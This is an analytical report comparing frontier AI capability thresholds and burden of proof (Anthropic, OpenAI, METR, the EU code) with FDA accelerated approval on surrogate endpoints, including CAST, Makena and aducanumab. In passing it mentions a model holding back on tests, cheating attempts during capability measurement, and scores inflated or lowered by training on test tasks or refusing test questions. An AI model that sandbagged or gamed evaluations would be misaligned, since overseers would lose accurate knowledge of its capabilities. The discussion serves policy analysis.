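For AI models, the choice is between restricting a model that somebody has shown to be over the limit and restricting one that nobody has shown to be under it. Suppose that "shown" means a probability of at least 95%. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol would be:

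| Treatment of cheating attempts | Chance of being over 40 hours | If the regulator must show that the model is over | If the developer must show that the model is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 2.5% | No restriction | No restriction |
| Leave them out | 63% to 75% | No restriction | Restriction |
| Count them as successes | close to certain | Restriction | Restriction |

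The burden of proof changes the outcome only when METR leaves the attempts out. More generally, it matters whenever the chance that a model is over the limit is between 5% and 95%, and poor measurement puts more models in that range. If measured horizons are accurate to within a factor of 3.5, the burden of proof decides the outcome for any estimate between 14 and 114 hours. Accuracy to within a factor of 1.5 would narrow that range to about 28 to 56 hours.

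The main argument for putting the burden on developers is that they have the model, the internal test results and the money for more tests. They have a reason to reduce uncertainty if it counts against them, but might prefer not to investigate if it counts in their favour.

Developers can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, which is an argument against requiring them to do so. One success shows that the model can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the testers gave it poor instructions or that it held back. A developer could test honestly for months and still be unable to rule the ability out. The principle that a government should justify its restrictions also counts against the requirement, more strongly when the restriction is a ban than when it is a filter on a few kinds of request.

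### What companies and the EU have done

In May 2025 Anthropic took the burden of proof on itself when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to make its weights harder to steal. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed these safeguards. The company had not established that Opus 4 needed them, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reported that it could not rule this out.

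Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard to Opus 4 than it was sure the model needed. The decision was provisional. Anthropic said it would keep testing and might remove or adjust the protections if the model was below the threshold. It also ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards. It had therefore applied the same demanding test to both thresholds, and Opus 4 passed the test only for the higher one.

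OpenAI did much the same two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry. It treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way in August. In both system cards, OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

METR instead relied on its best judgement, without a robust measurement, when it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI would have needed stronger evidence under a rule that required it to rule out the capability. It's not obvious which standard should apply at Critical. A false alarm there would stop a company's work, but missing the capability could do far more damage than a miss at High.

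The history of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows the company moving away from fixed margins. An earlier version required a sixfold buffer in its testing. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the buffer with more general requirements because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The new rule, which was in force when Anthropic released Opus 4, required the company to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from the thresholds.

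The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It commits the company to keeping protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3, so a provisional measure for one model has become a company-wide minimum. For automated research, however, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both thresholds for automating AI research as "not reached".

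The EU has something closer to a guard band. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to define criteria for acceptable risk, usually as tiers of capability, and to apply them with a safety margin. The margin must allow for uncertainty in the evaluations, including the possibility that testers missed some of what the model can do. It must also allow for improvements after the assessment and for safeguards that people get around. Signatories then use the result to decide whether to proceed.

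The Code requires the margin to be appropriate to the risk but gives no number. This avoids the false precision of a fixed margin, but each developer can choose a different one, and a regulator who thinks a margin is too small has no figure to compare it with. The Code would be easier to enforce if developers had to publish the margin, the scoring rule and the probability of error they would accept.

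### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

In November 2026 METR reviewed a case where the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that automates research, partly because faster AI research could bring every other dangerous capability sooner. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

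Doubling here means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. At double speed, the gain in a year would be 81-fold, or nine times nine. Anthropic compares the current pace both with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it observed over at least three model generations before AI contributed much.

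In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

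METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. If a company reports "less than two" without the uncertainty, readers can't tell that its models may already have crossed the threshold.

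METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, had already found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could reach this judgement about the burden of proof without believing that the risk was high.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is a 95% interval and the regulator reads it as a probability distribution, the true figure has a roughly 40% chance of being above two. Different assumptions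 about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Even with more data, the choice of method could put the estimate on either side of the limit, as it could with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger. Its policy refers to the fastest earlier pace, and using that as the baseline would give a lower ratio.

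Informed people could therefore describe the same situation differently. In its investor prospectus, published in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

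Outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, it must obtain a full external review of any risk report on that model from which it has redacted important evidence. If it also has a clear lead over its competitors, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Both requirements depend on Anthropic's own judgment that the model has crossed. METR reviewed the evidence in this case anyway, but a regulator who wanted such reviews in every close case would have to require them when a crossing is plausible, before the company reaches a conclusion.

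### Whether precaution makes thresholds empty

If "we cannot rule it out" is enough to trigger a measure, a threshold may stop distinguishing between models. Each new frontier model tends to be more capable than the last, and developers run out of tests that are hard enough to show a model's limits. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains in capability. When a model gets nearly full marks on every test, developers cannot use those tests to show that its capabilities are below a threshold. Eventually every new model falls under the rule.

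The difference between a model that has reached a threshold and one that is treated as if it had can also be hard to follow. After Anthropic released Opus 4, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how the company told the two apart and asked whether it had technically broken an earlier commitment.

Developers who keep triggering a threshold may also move it. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. Since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. As The Next Web points out, the August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models might significantly help such people, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the change was meant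 to track the threat more closely. That may be right, since a threshold should describe the danger as accurately as possible. But a company that rewrites its own threshold while its models are close to it needs others to trust it a great deal.

Defenders of precaution can answer that it has not meant treating every model as over every threshold. Sonnet 3.7 did not need the ASL-3 safeguards. Opus 4 got them, but Anthropic (2025) determined in a pilot risk report that it had not crossed the company's higher threshold for AI research. And if all new models really can help a novice build a weapon, a safeguard that applies to all of them is working as intended.

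A precautionary rule can also remain meaningful if its safeguards are temporary and the developer can get them lifted. The rule could specify what evidence this would take and require a regulator to approve any change to the threshold, so that a developer could not escape by redefining the threshold. Anthropic took a step in this direction when it said it might remove or adjust the Opus 4 protections if the model proved to be below the threshold, though it did not commit to doing so.

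This answer works best for safeguards that leave a model useful to almost everyone, such as filters that block help with biological weapons. It is much weaker for halting work on a model. A rule that stopped work on any model without a robust measurement would have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and that model later scored about the same as its contemporaries on benchmarks.

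## How drugs are approved on indirect evidence

Drug regulators often have to decide on a medicine before anyone knows whether it helps patients feel better, function better or live longer, because these effects can take years to observe. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, can be measured sooner. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a formal route for approving drugs on surrogate endpoints. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial to find out whether the drug helps patients.

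### Why regulators accept surrogates

*Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces accelerated approval to the AIDS crisis, when the usual trial standards delayed treatments for people with a fatal disease. A blood test could show within 24 weeks whether a drug was suppressing HIV, long before a trial could show whether patients lived longer.

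The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guide for drug companies, explains that surrogates are useful when a disease progresses slowly or when the events a drug should prevent are rare. Suppose 2% of patients have a stroke each year and a drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. Treating 1,000 people for a year prevents five strokes, which a trial of that size could easily miss. The same drug's effect on blood pressure might be obvious in a hundred people within weeks.

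Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that early approval also lets small biotechnology companies earn revenue sooner, and that some treatments might not be developed without it.

Approving a drug on a surrogate risks exposing patients to the side effects of one that turns out not to help them. Surrogates predict benefit but provide little information about harm. The trials behind an early approval also tend to be small or short, so they can miss side effects that are rare or slow to appear.

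### What makes a surrogate valid

A surrogate can be closely tied to a disease and still be useless for judging a drug. In the FDA's example, a fever is a sign of an infection, but a drug that lowers the fever may do nothing to the infection. Blood pressure is a much better surrogate, because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes and heart disease.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal definition. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for testing surrogates, gives its main condition, which can be simplified to:

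P(death | surrogate, treatment) = P(death | surrogate)

The left side is the chance that a patient dies, given the patient's surrogate result and treatment. The right side is the chance given the surrogate result alone. If the two are equal, the treatment affects survival only through the surrogate, and knowing which drug a patient took doesn't improve a prediction of death already based on the surrogate result.

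Researchers usually turn Prentice's definition into four checks, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applied to a multiple sclerosis drug:

1. The treatment improves the real outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the real outcome are correlated.
4. Once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate, the treatment has no statistically significant effect on the real outcome.

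In that study the surrogate was the number of relapses in the first year, and the real outcome was lasting disability at two years.

These checks are hard to use. The first requires a trial that has already measured the real outcome, so they cannot help with a drug that has had no such trial. The fourth treats the absence of a significant effect as evidence of no effect, but a trial may miss a real effect because it is too small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as one reason researchers moved to methods that combine many trials. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement very high and probably unrealistic. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, credits the definition with making people look for formal evidence, but thinks it may also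 have made them too pessimistic about finding any good surrogate.

### A drug that improves the surrogate and harms the patient

The third check, a correlation across patients, is the easiest to pass and the most misleading by itself. In a hypothetical trial of 2,000 people who have had heart attacks, some have frequent premature heartbeats, and those people are more likely to die. Half of the participants get a drug that suppresses the premature beats, and the other half get a placebo.

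| | Placebo (1,000 patients) | Drug (1,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent premature beats | 800 patients, 80 deaths (10%) | 200 patients, 32 deaths (16%) |
| Few premature beats | 200 patients, 10 deaths (5%) | 800 patients, 88 deaths (11%) |
| All patients | 90 deaths | 120 deaths |

The drug greatly improves the surrogate, cutting the number of patients with frequent beats from 800 to 200. If the death rates in the placebo group still applied, deaths would fall from 90 to 60. But a side effect adds six percentage points to every patient's risk of death, so 120 people die.

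In both groups, patients with few premature beats die less often than patients with many. A researcher who looked only at the patients on the drug could wrongly conclude that it was saving those with few beats. But among patients with few premature beats, the death rate is 5% on placebo and 11% on the drug. Treatment therefore affects the death rate even when the surrogate result is the same, which violates Prentice's condition.

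To learn whether a surrogate is a good guide to new drugs, researchers need a correlation of treatment effects across trials. For each past trial they calculate how much the drug changed the surrogate and how much it changed the real outcome. They then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

Each trial provides one point, pairing a drug's effect on the surrogate with its effect on survival. If drugs that shrank tumours in an extra 10%, 20% and 30% of patients extended life by one, two and three months, the surrogate would look useful. If the gains were three months, none and one month, it would not, even if patients whose tumours shrank outlived the other patients in every trial. The FDA considers this kind of evidence typically the strongest support for a surrogate. It is scarce, particularly for rare diseases, because each point requires a trial that measured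 the real outcome. A new drug may also work differently from those already tested, so the FDA gives more weight to trials of closely related drugs.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Something close to the invented example happened in the 1980s. Patients who had frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had drugs that suppressed those beats. The FDA approved one of them, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that early safety data had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats prevented sudden death.

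The investigators recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable heart monitor. They first tried the study drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) on each patient to find one that suppressed the beats. Only patients who responded entered the main trial, where the investigators randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. The trial was a direct test of the surrogate because the drug had already suppressed premature beats in everyone who took part.

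An interim analysis in 1989 found that more patients were dying on encainide and flecainide than on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs after patients had been in the trial for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives a relative risk of 2.5 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 for death from an arrhythmia. Those ratios match the investigators' first analysis, but their final count, published in 1991, gave slightly lower ones.

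| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The investigators continued to test moricizine in a second trial, CAST II, which they also stopped early. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

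The drugs had suppressed the premature beats as intended. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that arrhythmias and episodes of poor blood supply to the heart were about as common in patients on the drugs as in those on placebo, but were more often fatal in patients on the drugs. Researchers could detect this only by comparing deaths in the two groups, not by measuring premature beats.

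Doctors may then have read too much into the trial. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended its results to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, they replaced flecainide with another class of drugs with serious side effects of its own. CAST is strong evidence about the drugs it tested in people who had recently had a heart attack. It also shows that a plausible surrogate can point in the wrong direction, but not how often this happens.

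### How accelerated approval works

The FDA proposed its accelerated approval rule in April 1992 and issued it that December, three years after the first CAST results. Congress put the route into law in 1997 and revised it in 2012 and 2022. The FDA used it 278 times between 1992 and 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

To qualify for approval on indirect evidence, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The FDA must also consider how severe and rare the condition is. A company cannot use this route if a proper confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

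The law, published on govinfo as *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, requires a drug to have an effect on a surrogate endpoint that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". The FDA may also accept an effect on an intermediate clinical endpoint, a real but early or partial benefit to patients, if it is reasonably likely to predict the benefit that matters most.

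This standard relaxes only the evidence required to link the surrogate to the patient's health, though it is often mistaken for a lower standard overall. The company must still provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies, as it would for ordinary approval, but this can be evidence that the drug changes the surrogate. A validated surrogate, such as blood pressure, is linked to health strongly enough to support ordinary approval. If the link is weak, the FDA should grant neither ordinary nor accelerated approval.

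The law sets no probability for "reasonably likely". The FDA calls it a matter of judgment, and that judgment can be very lenient. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which the body cannot make the muscle protein dystrophin. The drug had produced less than 1% of the normal dystrophin level, though Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought patients would need at least 10% for a benefit to be reasonably likely.

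By the day it approves a drug, the FDA has to set the conditions for a confirmatory trial of the drug's real benefit, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company can, for example, continue the trial that measured the surrogate until it also measures survival, or test the drug at an earlier stage of the same disease. For HIV drugs, the FDA used to accept 24 weeks of viral suppression for early approval and 48 weeks of the same surrogate as confirmation. For cancer drugs, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) gives the median time from accelerated approval to confirmed benefit as about three years.

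Meanwhile, the company has to tell doctors and patients on the label that the benefit is uncertain, and it normally submits its advertising to the FDA before using it.

**Conversion or withdrawal.** If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA lifts the requirement and the drug has an ordinary approval. The FDA may withdraw the approval on any of four grounds: the company does not carry out the trial with due diligence, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, other evidence shows that the drug's safety or effectiveness has not been established, or the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material. A failed trial does not automatically end the approval, so the drug stays on the market until the FDA or the company acts.

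### What the 2022 law added

Before 2022, a company that had won early approval had less reason to hurry its confirmatory trial. The drug was already on sale, and the trial would cost money and might show that the drug didn't work. Approval also made the trial harder to run, because few patients will accept a chance of getting a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. A 2022 government investigation, cited by Kaltenboeck and colleagues, found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials and that the trials for 35 of them were behind their original schedule.

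The law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. In its 2025 draft guidance, the FDA says it generally intends to require this, and it proposes three tests for whether a trial is under way. The trial must have a realistic completion date, the company's progress and plans must give enough assurance that it will meet that date, and patient enrolment must have started. If the FDA expects enrolment to be especially difficult after approval, it may require the company to finish enrolling first. It may approve a drug before the trial is under way for some very rare diseases, or for an infection when there is no outbreak in which to test the drug.

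Companies also have to report on their trials about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA has to publish that information. If the FDA decides that a drug doesn't need a confirmatory trial, it has to publish its reasons.

The law replaced the old hearing with a quicker withdrawal procedure. The FDA notifies the company, explains its reasons and invites public comment. The company can ask for a meeting and appeal in writing to the head of the FDA or to a senior official who took no part in the proposal. It can also ask for a meeting of outside advisers if no such advisers have considered the issues.

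Companies have contested only three withdrawals. Under the old procedure, it took 11 months to withdraw approval of Avastin for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth. Under the new procedure, it took seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. That is faster, but a single case is weak evidence, and seven months is still a long time to leave a drug on sale after the regulator has concluded that it should be withdrawn.

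### FDA changes in 2025 and 2026

The law gave the FDA until mid-2024 to publish draft guidance on these powers, and a year after public comments closed to finish it. The FDA published the main draft in December 2024. Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance for Industry Regarding Accelerated Approval* gives 4 February 2025 as the deadline for comments, so the final version was due in February 2026. Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the FDA had still not published it, though the agency was already building on the draft. The powers come from the statute and do not depend on the guidance.

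The FDA has been getting more flexible about treatments for rare diseases. In February 2026 it published draft guidance on a "plausible mechanism" framework for treatments designed for individual patients with a known genetic defect. MyChesCo's *FDA Unveils Ultra-Rare Therapy Path, Fast-Tracks Lung Drug* reports that the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, wanted requirements that suit very small groups of patients. When only a handful of people have a disease, nobody can run the trials that would validate a surrogate, so the regulator has to rely more on understanding the biology. Jensen's *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) reported a broader framework for rare diseases in October. One analyst expected it to make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors.

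Regulators also rely on surrogates outside accelerated approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in the medical journal JAMA, which found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over two decades were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogates. Ordinary approvals do not come with the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval normally requires, so the strict conditions cover only some of the decisions that rest on indirect evidence.

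### Europe's one-year licence

The European Union's equivalent is the conditional marketing authorisation. EU law allows it when the benefits of a drug appear to outweigh its risks, the drug meets an unmet need and the company is likely to be able to supply the missing data. The advantage of having the drug immediately must also outweigh the risk of acting on incomplete evidence. A drug can qualify even if its data are incomplete for some reason other than reliance on a surrogate.

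The authorisation lasts one year. According to guidance from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), it comes with specific obligations, which EMA publishes and reviews annually. Under these obligations, according to PPRI's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, the company has to complete existing studies or start new ones, within a published timetable, to confirm that the benefits outweigh the risks. It also has to apply for renewal, with an interim report, at least six months before the authorisation expires, so the first application is due about six months after the authorisation begins.

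The main difference from the American route is that a conditional authorisation expires unless the company applies to renew it, whereas an accelerated approval continues until the FDA withdraws it. A company that wants to keep its drug on sale can therefore gain from delay under the American route, but has to keep producing evidence under a conditional authorisation. Annual renewal can still become a formality, especially when the regulator would be taking away a drug that patients already depend on.

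### Adaptive licensing

Under both systems, regulators still make one large decision, after which doctors can prescribe the drug to everyone the licence covers. In 2012 Hans-Georg Eichler of the EMA and colleagues proposed adaptive licensing, a more gradual approach. *Accelerating development, registration and access to medicines for rare diseases* contrasts it with the usual presumption that a drug becomes safe and effective on the day it receives a licence.

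*Hurdles and delays in access to anti-cancer drugs in Europe* describes adaptive licensing, in which the regulator and the company plan several stages of licensing in advance. The regulator first authorises the drug for a restricted group of patients. The company collects data on them, and the regulator reviews the data and adjusts the licence, widening access if the evidence supports it. For example, a cancer drug might go first to people for whom every other treatment has failed. If a register of those patients showed that the benefits outweighed the harms, the regulator could extend the licence to people at an earlier stage of the disease.

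This limits how many people a mistake can hurt, and the people who take the greatest risk are those with the fewest alternatives. But it works only if doctors keep to the restricted group when they prescribe the drug, so *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways*, a follow-up from 2015, lists targeted prescribing among the approach's requirements. Health insurers also have to pay for a drug whose value is uncertain. *Enhancing translational research impact through collaborative process innovation*, a later account of the project, notes that earlier access on less evidence increased the risk for regulators and insurers, and potentially for companies. The proposal led to an EMA pilot, and some of those involved renamed the approach "adaptive pathways" because licensing was only one of the steps in getting a drug to patients.

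### Capability scores as surrogates

A capability score predicts an AI model's real-world harm in roughly the way that a surrogate endpoint predicts a drug's benefit, such as longer survival. The other parts of the drug approval system also have counterparts for AI.

| Drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|
| Surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage | Capability score, such as a time horizon |
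| Intermediate clinical endpoint | Controlled study of whether novices do better at a safe stand-in for a dangerous task when they have the model |
| Survival | Harm in the world, such as successful attacks on hospital networks |
| Trials showing that changes in the surrogate predict changes in survival | Evidence that higher scores lead to more harm |
| Accelerated approval | Release under conditions, before anyone knows how much harm will follow |
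| Confirmatory trial | Monitoring and incident records after release |
| Withdrawal | Switching off hosted access |

Two models with the same score can pose different risks, because one developer may filter dangerous requests and keep the model on its own computers while another publishes the weights. As a surrogate for risk, a score therefore fails Prentice's condition, which would require models with the same score to pose the same risk, whatever else differed between them. A score can at best be a surrogate for what a model can do, so the regulator has to assess the safeguards and the form of release separately.

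The difference between the two kinds of correlation also applies to AI test scores. More capable models may both score higher and cause more harm, but not everything that raises a score raises the danger. If a developer trains a model on a test's public tasks, the model's score can rise while its real-world ability stays the same, much as a fever drug lowers a patient's temperature without curing the infection. Training can also make a model refuse test questions that it could still answer for a determined attacker, which lowers the score without reducing the danger. To validate a score, researchers would have to compare changes in scores with changes in harm across many releases.

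The FDA can grant accelerated approval when it is unsure whether the surrogate predicts the outcome, but it requires solid evidence that the drug affects the surrogate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the surrogate score was also in dispute, so a regulator applying the FDA's standard would have had to ask for a better measurement before asking what the score predicted.

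## What became of drugs approved on surrogates, and what carries over

Regulators who grant accelerated approval are betting that a drug that improves a surrogate will also help patients. Most of the results so far are for cancer drugs. Most of these drugs kept their approval, but fewer than half have been shown in trials to help patients live longer or better.

### The record in cancer

The FDA approves a drug for one use at a time, so researchers count uses instead of drugs. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to ordinary approval, 30 had lost their approval and 34 were still waiting. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) looked at 90 uses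 approved between 2012 and 2020. A third study, summarised by the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024), looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 so that each had more than five years of follow-up.

| Study | Approvals followed | Converted to ordinary approval | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | Longer survival in 34 of the 102 converted |
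| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 57% | Longer survival in 27 of the 90 |
| Study summarised by AACR | 46 | 63% | Clinical benefit in 43% |

Conversion is therefore weak evidence that a drug helps. Of the 51 uses that the FDA converted in Naci and colleagues' sample, 26 had no evidence of longer survival, and the FDA had again relied on surrogates to convert them.

The survival counts probably understate the benefit. For 33 of the 90 uses, nobody knows whether patients live longer, in some cases because the trial had no comparison group. Kaltenboeck and colleagues add that patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides part of its effect.

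Early access to drugs can be worthwhile even when few succeed, if the successes are large. Naci and colleagues estimated that it gave about 179,000 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, 76,000 extra years of life by 2022. That averages about five months each, but three approvals produced 68% of the gain, and four uses shortened lives. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or roughly $263,000 per year of life gained. The researchers assumed no gain where survival data were missing.

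### Late trials

Confirmatory trials have been late for most of the programme's history. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that congressional auditors found only 64 of the 144 studies requested for drugs approved between 1992 and 2008 had been completed. A 2022 report by the health department's inspector general, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications*, found four drug applications whose trials were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

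The newest count, in Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late. The inspector general had earlier counted 35 applications with overdue trials. Because one study counted requirements and the other counted applications, the lower number may not mean that fewer trials are overdue.

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval seems to speed conversion. Among the converted cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median wait was 2.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't, though part of that gap may reflect better-organised companies. Drugs with a survival benefit also converted sooner, after a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest, so a long delay is weak evidence against the drug itself.

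Failed drugs now leave the market faster too. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 between 2013 and 2023. Such comparisons understate the time to withdrawal for recent approvals, because a drug approved in 2018 that will take ten years to withdraw is not yet in the figures.

### Makena

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on one trial of 463 women, in which 37.1% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on placebo. The trial was not designed to test whether fewer babies died or fell ill, and it did not show that they did. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) reports that the FDA's statistical reviewer, troubled by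 the lack of a second trial, supported approval only in the third round of review. Most of the reviewer's remaining doubts were left to the confirmatory trial.

The results of that trial came eight years after approval. The Center for Evidence-based Policy's *Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate (Makena) for Reducing the Risk of Preterm Birth* (2025) describes how the trial randomly assigned 1,708 women in nine countries to Makena or placebo. Births before 35 weeks occurred in 11.0% of the Makena group and 11.5% of the placebo group, a relative risk of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.26). The trial therefore found no significant effect on preterm birth, the surrogate on which Makena had been approved, or on illness and death among the babies, the benefit it was meant to confirm.

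Outside advisers then voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020. The company asked for a hearing, which the FDA took ten months to grant and another fourteen to hold.

According to Witten (2023), *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, the manufacturer, Covis, accepted that the trial had not verified a benefit to babies. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled lower-risk women, mostly outside the United States, and that the drug might still work in the women who needed it most. FDA staff searched both trials for a higher-risk group in which the drug worked better and found none. The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed the benefit and 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

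The FDA withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023, about three and a half years after the failed trial was published. From 2019 to 2021, at least 66,000 women on Medicaid received it or a generic version, at a cost of about $362 million. Private insurers could have stopped paying for it sooner, but *Publication of Makena negative confirmatory trial had little impact on payer behavior* (2023) found that they hardly reacted to the trial.

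Covis was able to keep selling the drug as long as informed people disagreed about it, and the close first vote showed that they did. A disputed capability estimate could likewise let an AI developer keep a model in use after release.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, clears a protein called amyloid that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials of identical design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. Six months later, with more data, Biogen announced that one of the trials had succeeded.

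*Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* (Heidebrink and Paulson, 2024) reports the results of the drug's two trials. In one, patients on the high dose worsened by 1.35 points over 18 months on an 18-point scale of impairment, compared with 1.74 points for those on placebo. Their decline was 22% slower, but the difference of 0.39 points is smaller than the smallest step on the scale. The other trial found no significant difference. Across both trials, 35% of patients on the high dose had brain swelling, and about a quarter of those had symptoms, most often headaches.

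In November 2020 the FDA asked eleven outside advisers whether the successful trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA then switched from asking whether the drug slowed the disease to asking whether it removed amyloid, and whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. It never put the new question to the advisers. On 7 June 2021 it granted accelerated approval and gave Biogen nine years to confirm the benefit. Three of the advisers resigned after the approval.

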